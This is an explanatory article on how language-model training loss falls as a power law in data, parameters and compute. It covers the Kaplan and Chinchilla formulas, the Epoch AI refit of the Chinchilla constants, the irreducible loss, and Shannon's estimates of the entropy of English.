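# Diminishing returns in neural network training: power-law loss curves and how much a model can still learn from data

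## Loss, training steps and power laws

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time so that the network predicts a set of examples better. Prediction error drops steeply at first and then ever more slowly, and over long stretches it roughly follows a power law, a relation in which one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured such relations in language models, which are networks that learn to predict text. Some of the trends span more than seven orders of magnitude.

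Developers use these curves to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on, because they can usually afford to train their largest models only once. The slope of a curve also measures how much a model still gains, on average, from more text.

### Next-token prediction and the loss

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every position, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next (the models of Kaplan and colleagues had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens). The right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data.

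Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives the following probabilities, which are invented, to the words that actually come next:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Minus natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
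| I really like | chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The model's loss on this sentence is 3.07, the average of the last column. This measure is called cross-entropy, and some developers report it as log-perplexity. Lower is better, and a model that gave probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero. Spreading the probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8.

Because the loss is logarithmic, multiplying the probability of a correct token by a given factor always lowers that token's loss by the same amount. Doubling the probability lowers the loss by 0.69, whether the rise is from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.4 to 0.8. These losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the sentence above has a loss of 3.07 nats, or 4.43 bits, per token.

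The average loss per token depends on the vocabulary. If another vocabulary split "chocolate" into two pieces, and the model gave the whole word the same probability as before, the total loss would stay at 9.21 nats, but the average over four tokens would drop to 2.30 even though the prediction was no better. Kaplan and colleagues therefore expect a change of vocabulary to rescale the loss by an overall factor, and losses from models with different vocabularies can't be compared directly.

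### Steps, batches and a single pass

At each step of training, the program takes a batch of text, computes the model's loss on it, works out which direction to move each parameter to lower that loss, and moves them all slightly. The learning rate sets how far they move. It usually rises from near zero over a short warm-up, and in many runs it then falls along a cosine curve until the end of training.

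*Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a study of what a model retains from a single example, describes a small training run for a model with 124 million parameters. Each batch holds 256 rows of 1,024 tokens, or 262,144 tokens, so the run's 9,536 steps cover 2,499,805,184 tokens. The learning rate peaks at 0.0006 at step 200 and ends at a tenth of that. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, was trained on about 15.1 trillion tokens, some 6,000 times as many as the smaller run.

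Tokens seen equal batch size times steps, so a step count means little without the batch size. The two are also not freely exchangeable. To reach a given loss, very large batches need the fewest steps and small batches need the fewest tokens. Kaplan and colleagues describe the trade-off with a relation from earlier work on batch size:

(S/S_min − 1)(T/T_min − 1) = 1

Here S and T are the steps and tokens that a run needs, and S_min and T_min are their smallest possible values. At the compromise point, called the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of both steps and tokens.

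The loss on the batches is the training loss. Developers also measure the loss on text they never train on, which is called the held-out, test or validation loss. *Learned, Then Lost* reserves about 10.5 million tokens for this. The gap between the two losses can grow when a model sees the same text many times, because it can memorise passages without getting better at new ones. This is called overfitting.

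In single-pass training, where each example comes up once, the gap between training loss and test loss nearly vanishes. The program computes a batch's loss before the model has learned anything from that batch, so each batch serves as a small test on unseen text. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019), whose title uses the term for one pass through a dataset, makes this observation and concludes that the average loss over the last few batches approximates the test loss. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) makes the corresponding theoretical point that a learner trained on an endless stream of new examples, drawn independently from one distribution, directly reduces its expected error on new data.

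Real training runs only approximate a single pass through the data, and the approximation is better for the corpus as a whole than for every source in it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) treat their smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of test loss because their corpus holds more tokens than they train on. But the final run of their largest model, Chinchilla, went through the Wikipedia portion 3.4 times and the main web portion 1.24 times, and used only about an eighth of the computer code.

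### Exponential decay and power-law decay

Many familiar processes slow down exponentially. A cooling cup of coffee, for example, loses a fixed fraction of its remaining excess heat every minute. A power law slows down differently, which determines how much further the loss can fall late in training. Both middle columns below start at 4 nats and reach 2 nats after ten units of training. The last column adds a constant floor of 1 nat to the power law. All the numbers are invented.

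| Units of training | Exponential | Power law, exponent 0.3 | Same power law plus a floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻³³ | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The exponential halves with every nine units of training, so by unit 100 it has almost stopped falling. The power law halves each time training increases tenfold. It can always halve again, but each halving takes ten times as much additional training as the one before. The power law lowers the loss by 2 nats between units 1 and 10, and by half a nat between units 100 and 1,000. Per unit of training, the loss falls about 400 times more slowly in the later stretch.

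Logarithmic axes make the pattern visible. If L = a·t^(−b), then taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log a − b·log t

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis stand for equal ratios, and a power law turns equal ratios of training into equal ratios of loss. An exponential becomes straight when only the loss axis is logarithmic. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, recommend such plots partly because small departures from the expected shape are easier to see in them.

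A floor in the loss makes the line curve. In the last column, the first tenfold increase in training multiplies the loss by 0.60, the next by 0.67 and the last by 0.75. Straight lines fitted to each stretch would give exponents of 0.22, 0.18 and 0.12, and a reader might conclude that learning was stalling, although the underlying exponent is 0.3 throughout. Subtracting the floor makes the line straight again, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states the power law for the excess loss, the loss minus its floor.

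Nobody observes the floor directly, so researchers have to estimate it from the bend in the curve, which can be too slight to notice over a short range. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of a floor in their data and fitted power laws without one, but they pointed out that the loss must flatten before it reaches zero because text is not perfectly predictable. Viering and Loog advise allowing for a non-zero floor in many problems. They also found no single curve shape that covers all of machine learning, and they review cases in which more data makes a model worse. Even for language models, *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the power law as a local empirical model that holds over large but finite ranges.

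### The three-term formula

The usual way to write the law for language models comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from many runs.

- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited model size and data. It stands for the part of the text that even an ideal predictor could not foresee.
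- A/N^α is the capacity term. A network with only N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor however well it is trained.
- B/D^β is the data term. The network has taken a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text, and so falls short of the best that a network of its size could do.

The reducible loss is the sum of the capacity and data terms. The saturation loss is E plus the capacity term, which is the loss a model of a given size would approach if it trained forever on fresh text.

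In another example with invented values, E is 1.5 nats, the capacity term is 0.2 and the data term is 0.4, for a loss of 2.1. With β at 0.3, ten times the data halves the data term, and the loss falls to 1.9. A hundred times the data brings it to 1.8. No amount of data takes this model below its saturation loss of 1.7. Getting below 1.7 requires a larger model, but with the original data, increasing model size alone cannot bring the loss below 1.9.

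Hoffmann and colleagues compare three predictors: the ideal one, the best possible network with N parameters, and the network that a single pass over D tokens actually produces. By definition, the trained network's loss equals the ideal predictor's loss, plus the gap between the ideal predictor and the best network of that size, plus the gap between that best network and the trained one. The formula also assumes that both gaps shrink as power laws and that the second gap depends only on D. The decomposition doesn't require the second gap to depend only on D, since a large network might well learn from a given text faster than a small one.

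Kaplan and colleagues use another form, which puts N and D inside one bracket so that the two effects interact. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the three-term formula as easy to interpret and useful for working out the best use of compute, but says that it often fits significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. The formula is best taken as a summary of measurements. Its terms have a clear meaning, but their values depend somewhat on the choice of form.

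### Three curves that look alike

Loss falls steeply and then flattens when plotted against almost any measure of training, so these plots are easy to confuse. Three of them need separate names.

The within-run curve shows one model's loss at each step of a training run. The data curve shows the final losses of separate runs, which train models of the same size on different amounts of data. The compute curve shows the lowest loss that any combination of model size and amount of data achieves for a given amount of computation.

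The established terms do not help much. Viering and Loog reserve "learning curve" for loss against dataset size and call loss over a training run a "training curve", but they note that many practitioners call both "learning curves". Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish "observation" from "iteration" learning curves and warn that the two look similar but mean different things. An iteration curve shows how much the learner can get from repeated passes over a fixed dataset, whereas an observation curve shows what happens as the dataset grows.

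The compute curve differs from both because its points come from models of different sizes. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations. For each token, about two operations per parameter go to making the prediction and about four to working out the adjustments. To trace the curve, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters for four different lengths each, then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. In the three-term formula, dividing compute C optimally between model size and data makes both reducible terms shrink as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). An exponent from one curve therefore can't be used as the slope of another. If α and β were both 0.3, for example, the compute exponent would be −0.15. Ten times the data would halve the data term, but ten times the compute would cut the reducible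 loss by only about 29%, because the extra compute is split between parameters and tokens.

The within-run curve and the data curve are more closely related. One long run can replace many short ones under two conditions, which would save a great deal of money.

In single-pass training, each step uses new text, so a model halfway through a run has seen exactly the text it would have seen in a run half as long. This is not true when data is repeated. Kaplan and colleagues measured their data curve by training one model on fixed subsets of a corpus until the held-out loss stopped improving, so each point reflects what the model could learn from a subset over as many passes as it needed.

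The other condition concerns the learning rate. Halfway through a cosine schedule, the learning rate is still high, so the model's loss is higher than it would be if the rate had already come down. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss partway through a long cosine run is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point. In their view, Kaplan and colleagues had treated such mid-run losses as final and so underestimated how well models do when trained on less data, which contributed to the advice to put extra compute mostly into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues' tests showed clearly worse results when the cosine schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

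Other schedules come closer to meeting the condition. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) describes a schedule that holds the learning rate constant and lowers it only in a short final phase, the cooldown. Researchers can save copies of the model during one long run and run a cooldown from each, which gives final losses for several training lengths. In tests with a 210-million-parameter model, these losses matched those of separately planned cosine runs almost perfectly.

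Averaging the parameters over recent steps can fully or almost fully replace the cooldown. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tuned a separate cosine run for each of several training lengths and tested whether one continuous run could match them all. A single cosine run had a much higher loss at intermediate points than the runs tuned for those lengths. A single run with a constant learning rate and averaged parameters stayed close to the tuned runs, as did one whose learning rate declined with the inverse square root of the step count. The models had only 150 and 300 million parameters, but the smaller one was trained on up to 32 times its compute-optimal number of tokens. Large-scale practice has moved the same way. All but the smallest of the *K2-Horizon* models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters, finish pre-training at their peak learning rate,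 and the developers average the final checkpoints instead of lowering the rate.

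## The measurements that established the power law

The commonly quoted figures for these curves come from a few studies published between 1993 and 2024. The experiments are now dated. The longest training runs behind the best-known formula used 500 billion tokens, about a thirtieth of what the largest K2-Horizon model received. But people still use the formulas, and the best-known one was first published with fitting errors that change its estimate of how much a model can still learn.

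### Digits, speech and images

Cortes, Jackel and colleagues built networks at AT&T Bell Laboratories to read handwritten digits, but training every candidate on the whole database was impractical. Choosing the network that does best on a small sample is risky because learning curves can cross. In *Learning Curves* (1993), they illustrate this with three classifiers, where the one that is best at 10,000 examples is no longer the best once the database has more than 15,000.

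Their solution was to extrapolate each curve. They modelled the test error as a floor plus a power law in the number of training examples, l, and assumed that the error on the training examples themselves rises towards the same floor from below:

test error = a + b/l^α

training error = a − b/l^α

Adding the training and test errors gives 2a, which is twice the floor. Subtracting the training error from the test error gives 2b/l^α, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. This avoids guessing the floor from a slight bend in one curve. The method needs a clear gap between training and test error, but single-pass training has almost none, so it is of little help with today's language models.

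The most demanding test compared an early digit-reading network, LeNet, with an enlarged version. From three measurements on smaller training sets, Cortes and colleagues predicted that the new network's error on the full database of 60,000 examples would be less than half the old one's. They then trained the new network for three weeks, and the result agreed well with the prediction. In their experiments the exponent lay between 0.5 and 1, as the theory of the time predicted. It was smaller on tasks with a higher error floor, which the theory did not explain.

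Larger tasks had much smaller exponents. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years of GPU time at Baidu to study four kinds of task. For each task they took random subsets of a training set, each about twice the size of the one before, covering two to three orders of magnitude. At every size they searched for the model that did best on held-out data. Their main curves connect the results of these best models, so model size grows along with the data.

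| Task | Error measure | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, words | cross-entropy | 0.066 to 0.070 |
| Language models, characters | cross-entropy | 0.094 |
| Translation, German to English | share of tokens wrong | 0.128 |
| Speech recognition | share of characters wrong | 0.296 to 0.299 |
| Image classification | share of images wrong | 0.309 |
| Image classification | cross-entropy | 0.350 |

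The exponent depends on how error is measured as well as on the task. When the image classifiers were allowed five guesses per image instead of one, the exponent rose from 0.309 to 0.488.

The exponent also depends on how the curve is drawn. For translation, Hestness and colleagues trained two models of fixed size on every subset of the data and fitted a power law plus a constant to each model's results. The exponents were 0.360 for the model with 17 million parameters and 0.300 for the one with 48 million. The curve through the best model at each data size, fitted without a constant, had an exponent of only 0.128. An exponent therefore means little unless we know whether the model grew with the data and whether the fit included a constant.

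Sources quote different exponents for the language result, probably because the paper itself reports several. For word models, the main text gives 0.0656, to within 1%, for two network designs, while a table in the appendix gives 0.066 for one design and 0.070 for the other. For character models, the text gives 0.0936 with one optimiser and 0.0954 with another, and the table gives 0.094. A quoted exponent of 0.07 therefore refers to word models, and one of 0.09 to character models. With an exponent of 0.066, training on ten times as much text lowers the loss by 14%.

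Better model designs and optimisers lowered the curves but barely changed their slope, and the researchers never reached a floor on real tasks. When the larger language models began to drift above the straight line, the team took this as a sign of poor tuning and searched harder for good settings. The tuned models then landed on the line or just above it. This was sensible engineering, but the upper end of the curve deserves some caution because the expectation of a power law helped shape it.

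### Text without a floor

These language experiments used a type of recurrent network that is no longer common. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, ran similar experiments with transformers, the design used in nearly all current language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

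For the data curve they used a single design with 36 layers (about 700 million parameters) and fitted

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found that loss falls as a power law in the amount of training text, with an exponent of 0.095, so ten times the text lowers the loss by about 20%. Fitting model size and data together gave a slightly different exponent, 0.103. The joint formula did not fit the results for the smallest training set, about 20 million tokens. One pass through that set took only 40 steps, and the model began to overfit very early.

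A separate formula describes the loss of a model with N parameters partway through training:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of steps the run would have needed with a very large batch, which is fewer than it actually took. For a model with a billion parameters, the first term is 2.35 nats. The second is 0.31 nats at 10,000 steps and 0.05 at 100,000. The exponents 0.76 and 0.095 are not directly comparable, because 0.76 applies only to the part of the loss above the level that a model of this size would eventually reach, while 0.095 applies to the whole loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the formula to all steps after the warm-up and found that it works poorly early in training.

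The formula assumes unlimited data, which these runs only approximated. A standard run processed about 131 billion tokens (250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each), so it went through the corpus almost six times. The researchers saw no overfitting on the full corpus, except possibly in their largest models.

The step term shrinks quickly and the capacity term slowly, so the formula favours large models and short runs. It implies that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and that training should stop while the loss is still about 10% above its eventual level.

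Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. If compute was allocated as they advised, the loss should fall as compute to the power −0.050. But the amount of text in such runs grows so slowly that, according to the data curve, the loss could fall no faster than compute to the power −0.03. The two predictions cross at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens, a loss of 1.7 nats and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 9 × 10²³ operations. They warned that these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction and described the crossing point as still many orders of magnitude away. Two years later, training Chinchilla took about two-thirds of that compute.

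### Adding the floor

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added a constant to the power law and tried it on other kinds of data. They cut images, video and mathematics problems into tokens and trained transformers to predict the next one, just as with text. These are some of their fits:

| Data | Floor (nats per token) | Exponent, model size | Exponent, compute |
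|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Text | none fitted | 0.070 | 0.048 |

The floors in the table come from the fits against model size. The fits against compute should give the same floors, so they serve as a check. For the two sets of images, the floors agree to within 0.01 nats. For mathematics, the compute fit gives a floor of 0.14, half the value in the table, and the researchers suspect that the difference is a side effect of one training setting.

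The 8 × 8 images provide the best evidence that the loss follows a power law down to a floor. The estimated floor is 602 nats per image, and models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. The reducible loss was still following the power law when it had shrunk to around 1% of the total. No one has followed a language model's curve nearly that far. Even with results from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful floor for text. They also varied mainly model size and compute, so their work provides little evidence about the data exponent.

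Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, did estimate a floor for text. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. This let them vary both quantities widely and match each learning-rate schedule to its run. They then searched for the five constants that best reproduced the final losses, using a measure of fit that gives outliers less weight than squared error does. The result is the best-known formula in the field:

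L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For it, the formula predicts a loss of 1.99 nats, including a capacity term of 0.05 and a data term of 0.25. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.94 nats, with a capacity term of 0.08 and a data term of 0.16. Making the model four times smaller raises the predicted loss by 0.03 nats, which is less than the 0.09 by which the extra text lowers it.

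Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts. It also correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, which lowers the loss by itself. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that Chinchilla's training text, which was four times as large, was also more likely to include some of the test passages.

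### Why the advice on model size changed

For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the training text 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They compared the two recommendations at a training budget of 10²¹ operations, where the optimal model would have 4.7 billion parameters by Kaplan's rule and 2.9 billion by their own. They trained models of about those sizes, and the smaller one reached a lower final loss.

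The older study reached a different result partly because it relied on losses from partway through its runs, when the learning rate was still high. Hoffmann and colleagues also attribute the difference to model size, since many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of theirs had more than 500 million. The relation between compute and the best model size is slightly curved, so a straight line fitted to small models is inaccurate for large ones.

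The two groups counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because this made their trends cleaner. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but one of their small designs has about 0.4 million parameters by their count and another 6.4 million in its embeddings.

The Chinchilla runs differed from those behind the older advice in that their learning rate came down when the run ended. They did not reach convergence either, which is why the formula has a data term. A recent overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), attributes the older advice to the use of early, non-converged stretches of training instead of runs trained to convergence. The use of early stretches matches the account above, but the lack of convergence does not distinguish the older runs from Chinchilla's.

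The data exponents, 0.095 and 0.28, are mostly compatible because they describe different quantities. The smaller one describes the whole loss, while the larger one describes only the data term, which is left after subtracting the floor and the capacity term. Suppose a model of unlimited size follows the Chinchilla formula. Its loss falls from 2.93 to 2.34 between 1 and 10 billion tokens, which is inside the range of the older study. A power law without a floor that passes through those two points has an exponent of 0.098. The close match to 0.095 must be partly luck, since the two groups used different text and vocabularies. Between 1 and 10 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives an exponent of 0.020. A power law without a floor can therefore fit the earlier data very well and still greatly overestimate how much more data improves the loss in runs of today's length.

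### The refit of the Chinchilla data

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the institute Epoch AI set out to check the five constants. They used a scatter plot from the original paper, where each point is one training run. A point's position shows the model's size and compute, and its colour shows the loss. They converted the figure into a format that lists every point's coordinates and colour code, then matched each colour to the scale beside the plot. The scale has 256 shades, so they could read each loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs this way, but left five out of the main fit because those runs had unusually high losses and very little training text for their model size.

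| Constant | Original, unrounded | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The unrounded values come from comments that the original team left in the source files of its paper. One of the faults was rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because D is so large, this small change raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, which accounts for most of the visible mismatch between the published formula and the data.

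The remaining mismatch came from the fitting program, which averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the total error so small that the program stopped searching before it had found the best values. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this after the first version of the refit appeared.

The original paper had already shown signs of a problem. It estimated that the exponent for the best model size was between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, but the team had fewer than 500. The published constants also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on around 70 tokens per parameter. DeepMind had used 20, which is consistent with both the refit and two other methods in the original paper.

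The correction nearly halves the estimate of how much a model can still learn from more text, and counts the difference as part of the floor. With the original unrounded constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.92 nats, including 0.14 from the data term. With the refit, the predicted loss is 1.97 nats, including 0.075 from the data term. The predicted totals differ by only 0.05 nats, while Kaplan and colleagues saw variation of roughly 0.02 between runs with different random seeds.

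The constants only make sense as a set. The standard error of B is more than half of B, because a larger B with a larger β gives almost the same curve over the range of the data. Combining the refit's β with the original B would give Chinchilla a data term of 0.015 nats, a fifth of the refit's value. The refit is limited because it uses little more than half of the original runs, reads their losses from colours and assumes the three-term form.

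### How far the fits can be trusted

Small differences in an exponent lead to large differences in extrapolated predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute, and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which they described as comparable. But for a model with a trillion parameters, the methods predict optimal training sets of 21, 27 and 94 trillion tokens, the last of which comes from the faulty formula.

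Correcting the formula does not solve every problem. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the lower, middle and upper thirds of their compute curve, the slopes differed, which they thought suggested that the best models at very large budgets may be smaller than predicted. Giving outliers more weight also made the formula follow the small runs and predict the large ones badly.

The advice to scale models and data together has held up better than the individual constants. Hoffmann and colleagues got much the same result when they trained on a different collection of web text and on computer code. Besiroglu and colleagues cite two further confirmations, from Anil and colleagues in 2023 and Bi and colleagues in 2024. Bi and colleagues also found that better text shifts the balance towards larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the result also holds under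 sizable perturbations.

None of this confirms the loss floor, E. In the three-term formula, the best split of compute between parameters and tokens depends on A, B, α and β, but not on E. Two fits can therefore both give 20 tokens per parameter and still give different values for the lowest loss a model can reach.

Present-day models are trained well outside the range of these experiments. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model takes less compute to run afterwards, so developers often train small models for much longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. Its training was 30 times longer than the longest run behind the Chinchilla formula. If the formula still applied there, the data term would be 0.07 nats with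 the original unrounded constants and 0.03 with the refit. None of the runs behind either fit is long enough to show which is closer.

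## What the exponent and the irreducible loss mean

The two fits give different results for Llama 3 8B because they have different values for both the exponent β and the irreducible loss E. Each quantity has a simple meaning, but estimating either one requires an assumption about the other.

### The cost of halving the data term

The marginal gain is the fall in average loss that one more token of training data brings. Only the data term of the three-term formula depends on D, so the marginal gain is the slope of that term with its sign reversed:

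marginal gain = βB/D^(β+1)

Each additional token lowers the loss by the data term multiplied by β/D. This reduction shrinks faster than the data term because each new token is also a smaller share of all the tokens seen. With the refit's constants, another billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.01 nats after 14 billion tokens, but by only 0.00002 nats after 1.4 trillion, where Chinchilla's training ended.

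In proportional terms the gain is steady. At any point on the curve, 1% more data shrinks the data term by about β%. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, start from this constant ratio and derive the power law from it. The cost of halving follows too. If k times the data halves the data term, then B/(kD)^β is half of B/D^β. B and D cancel, which leaves k^β = 2, or

k = 2^(1/β)

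| Exponent | What it describes | Increase that halves it | Share removed by a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | Whole loss against data, no floor | about 1,500 times | 20% |
| 0.28 | Data term, original Chinchilla fit | 12 times | 48% |
| 1/3 | Data term, a convenient round value | 8 times | 54% |
| 0.366 | Data term, refit | 6.6 times | 57% |
| 1/6 | Reducible loss against compute | 64 times | 32% |

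The exponent 0.095 comes from Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which has no irreducible loss term, so 1,500 is the factor for halving the entire loss. The compute exponent is 1/6 when α and β are both 1/3. Halving the capacity term then takes eight times the parameters, and halving the data term takes eight times the tokens. Training compute grows with the product of parameters and tokens, so halving both terms takes 64 times the compute.

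When the exponent is small, a small error in it greatly changes how much more data is needed to halve the reducible loss. Lowering the exponent from 0.366 to 0.28 roughly doubles the factor by which the data must grow. Lowering it from 0.095 to 0.07, about the value that Hestness and colleagues found for word models, raises that factor from about 1,500 to 20,000.

Each tenfold increase in data removes the same fraction of the loss that more data can still remove. According to the refit, the data term still made up 0.075 nats of Chinchilla's loss. Ten times as much text would remove 0.043 nats, the next tenfold increase 0.018, and the one after that 0.008. The gains never reach zero, but together they can't exceed 0.075 nats. This assumes that the exponent stays the same far outside the measured range. Zhao and Ren caution that the exponent describes one family of models over the interval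 of the fit, and that a new data distribution or training method can change both the exponent and the irreducible loss.

### The floor as entropy

A small example shows what even an ideal predictor can't foresee. Suppose that writers who have got as far as "I really like" continue with "chocolate" half the time, and with "coffee" or "music" a quarter of the time each. (The numbers are invented.) The best a model can do is give the three words exactly those probabilities. Its average loss is then

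½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ¼ ln 4 = 1.04 nats

The irreducible loss is the entropy of the next word given its context. Suppose that in one context the next word is "chocolate" half the time, "music" a quarter of the time, and a third word the remaining quarter. The entropy is then 1.04 nats, and no model can have a lower average loss in that context. A model that swapped the probabilities of "chocolate" and "music" would have an average loss of 1.21 nats. The additional 0.17 nats is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

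*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that the same sum holds exactly for any model: the expected loss is the entropy of the next token given its context, plus the average divergence. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities are right. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) applies this to the three-term formula. E is the entropy, which exists because writers have many possible choices for the next word. The capacity and data terms together are the divergence.

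In simple cases, the irreducible loss exactly equals the entropy of the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* analyzes a learner that only counts how often each token follows each other token, in sequences where each token depends only on the one before it. The learner's expected loss is the entropy plus a term proportional to 1/D and some smaller terms. The exponent is therefore 1, so doubling the data halves the main reducible term.

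For real text and real networks, E equals the entropy of the data only if a transformer given unlimited data, and then unlimited size, would reproduce the distribution of the data exactly. Henighan and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. If transformers could not learn some regularities in text at any size, E would also include the loss from missing them.

Because most of the total loss may be entropy, a small percentage fall in the total can be a large percentage fall in the reducible part. Henighan and colleagues found a sign of this when they took models trained to predict images and trained them further to classify photographs. Classification kept improving with model size along a power law, even where the loss on predicting images had begun to level off.

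### Shannon's guessing game

Estimates of the entropy of English are much older than language models. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated it with a guessing game. A subject saw the beginning of a passage and guessed at the next character, one of 26 letters or a space, until the guess was right. In one demonstration, most of the wrong guesses came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

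For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 short passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and recorded how many guesses a subject took to get each letter. In a further test with 100 letters of context, the subject's first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

To get from guesses to entropy, Shannon imagined that the subject had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the list of guess counts, the twin could reconstruct the text, so the list carries as much information as the text. If q₁ is the share of letters that took one guess, q₂ the share that took two, and so on, the entropy per letter can be at most

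−Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

With 100 letters of context, this upper bound was 1.3 bits per letter, and Shannon's lower bound was 0.6 bits. Shannon proved the lower bound for an ideal guesser and argued from rough calculations that it would also hold for a human.

Later estimates vary considerably. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists 1.25 to 1.35 bits per character from an experiment in which people bet on the next character, 1.46 from data compression, and 1.77 from a string-matching method.

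Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, repeated Shannon's game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The estimate from all sessions was about 1.4 bits per character. The 1,000 best sessions gave 1.22, which the researchers prefer because entropy concerns the best possible prediction. They also found that samples of 100 sessions from their data tended to give too low a value, because rare outcomes often didn't appear, so Shannon's upper bound may be too low as well.

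Ren and colleagues also mention a neural network that had already reached 1.08 bits per character on Wikipedia text. The human estimate came from different text and used contexts of up to 70 characters, while the network used several hundred or more. Still, a human score is only another upper bound on the entropy, because any predictor, human or machine, has an average loss at or above the entropy on new text. We can't tell how far above from the score alone.

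### Context length and Hilberg's hypothesis

Shannon's upper bound fell from 4.03 bits with no context to 2.1 with 14 letters and 1.3 with 100. Strictly, the entropy of a language is the limit of this sequence as the context grows. Shannon expected structure across paragraphs and chapters to lower the value further, but warned that it would also become more erratic and depend more on the type of text.

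In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued from Shannon's data that the entropy of the next character falls toward zero in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of characters of context. The total information in a text would then grow only as √N, so a text four times as long would carry twice as much. More recent versions of Hilberg's hypothesis allow other exponents and a floor above zero.

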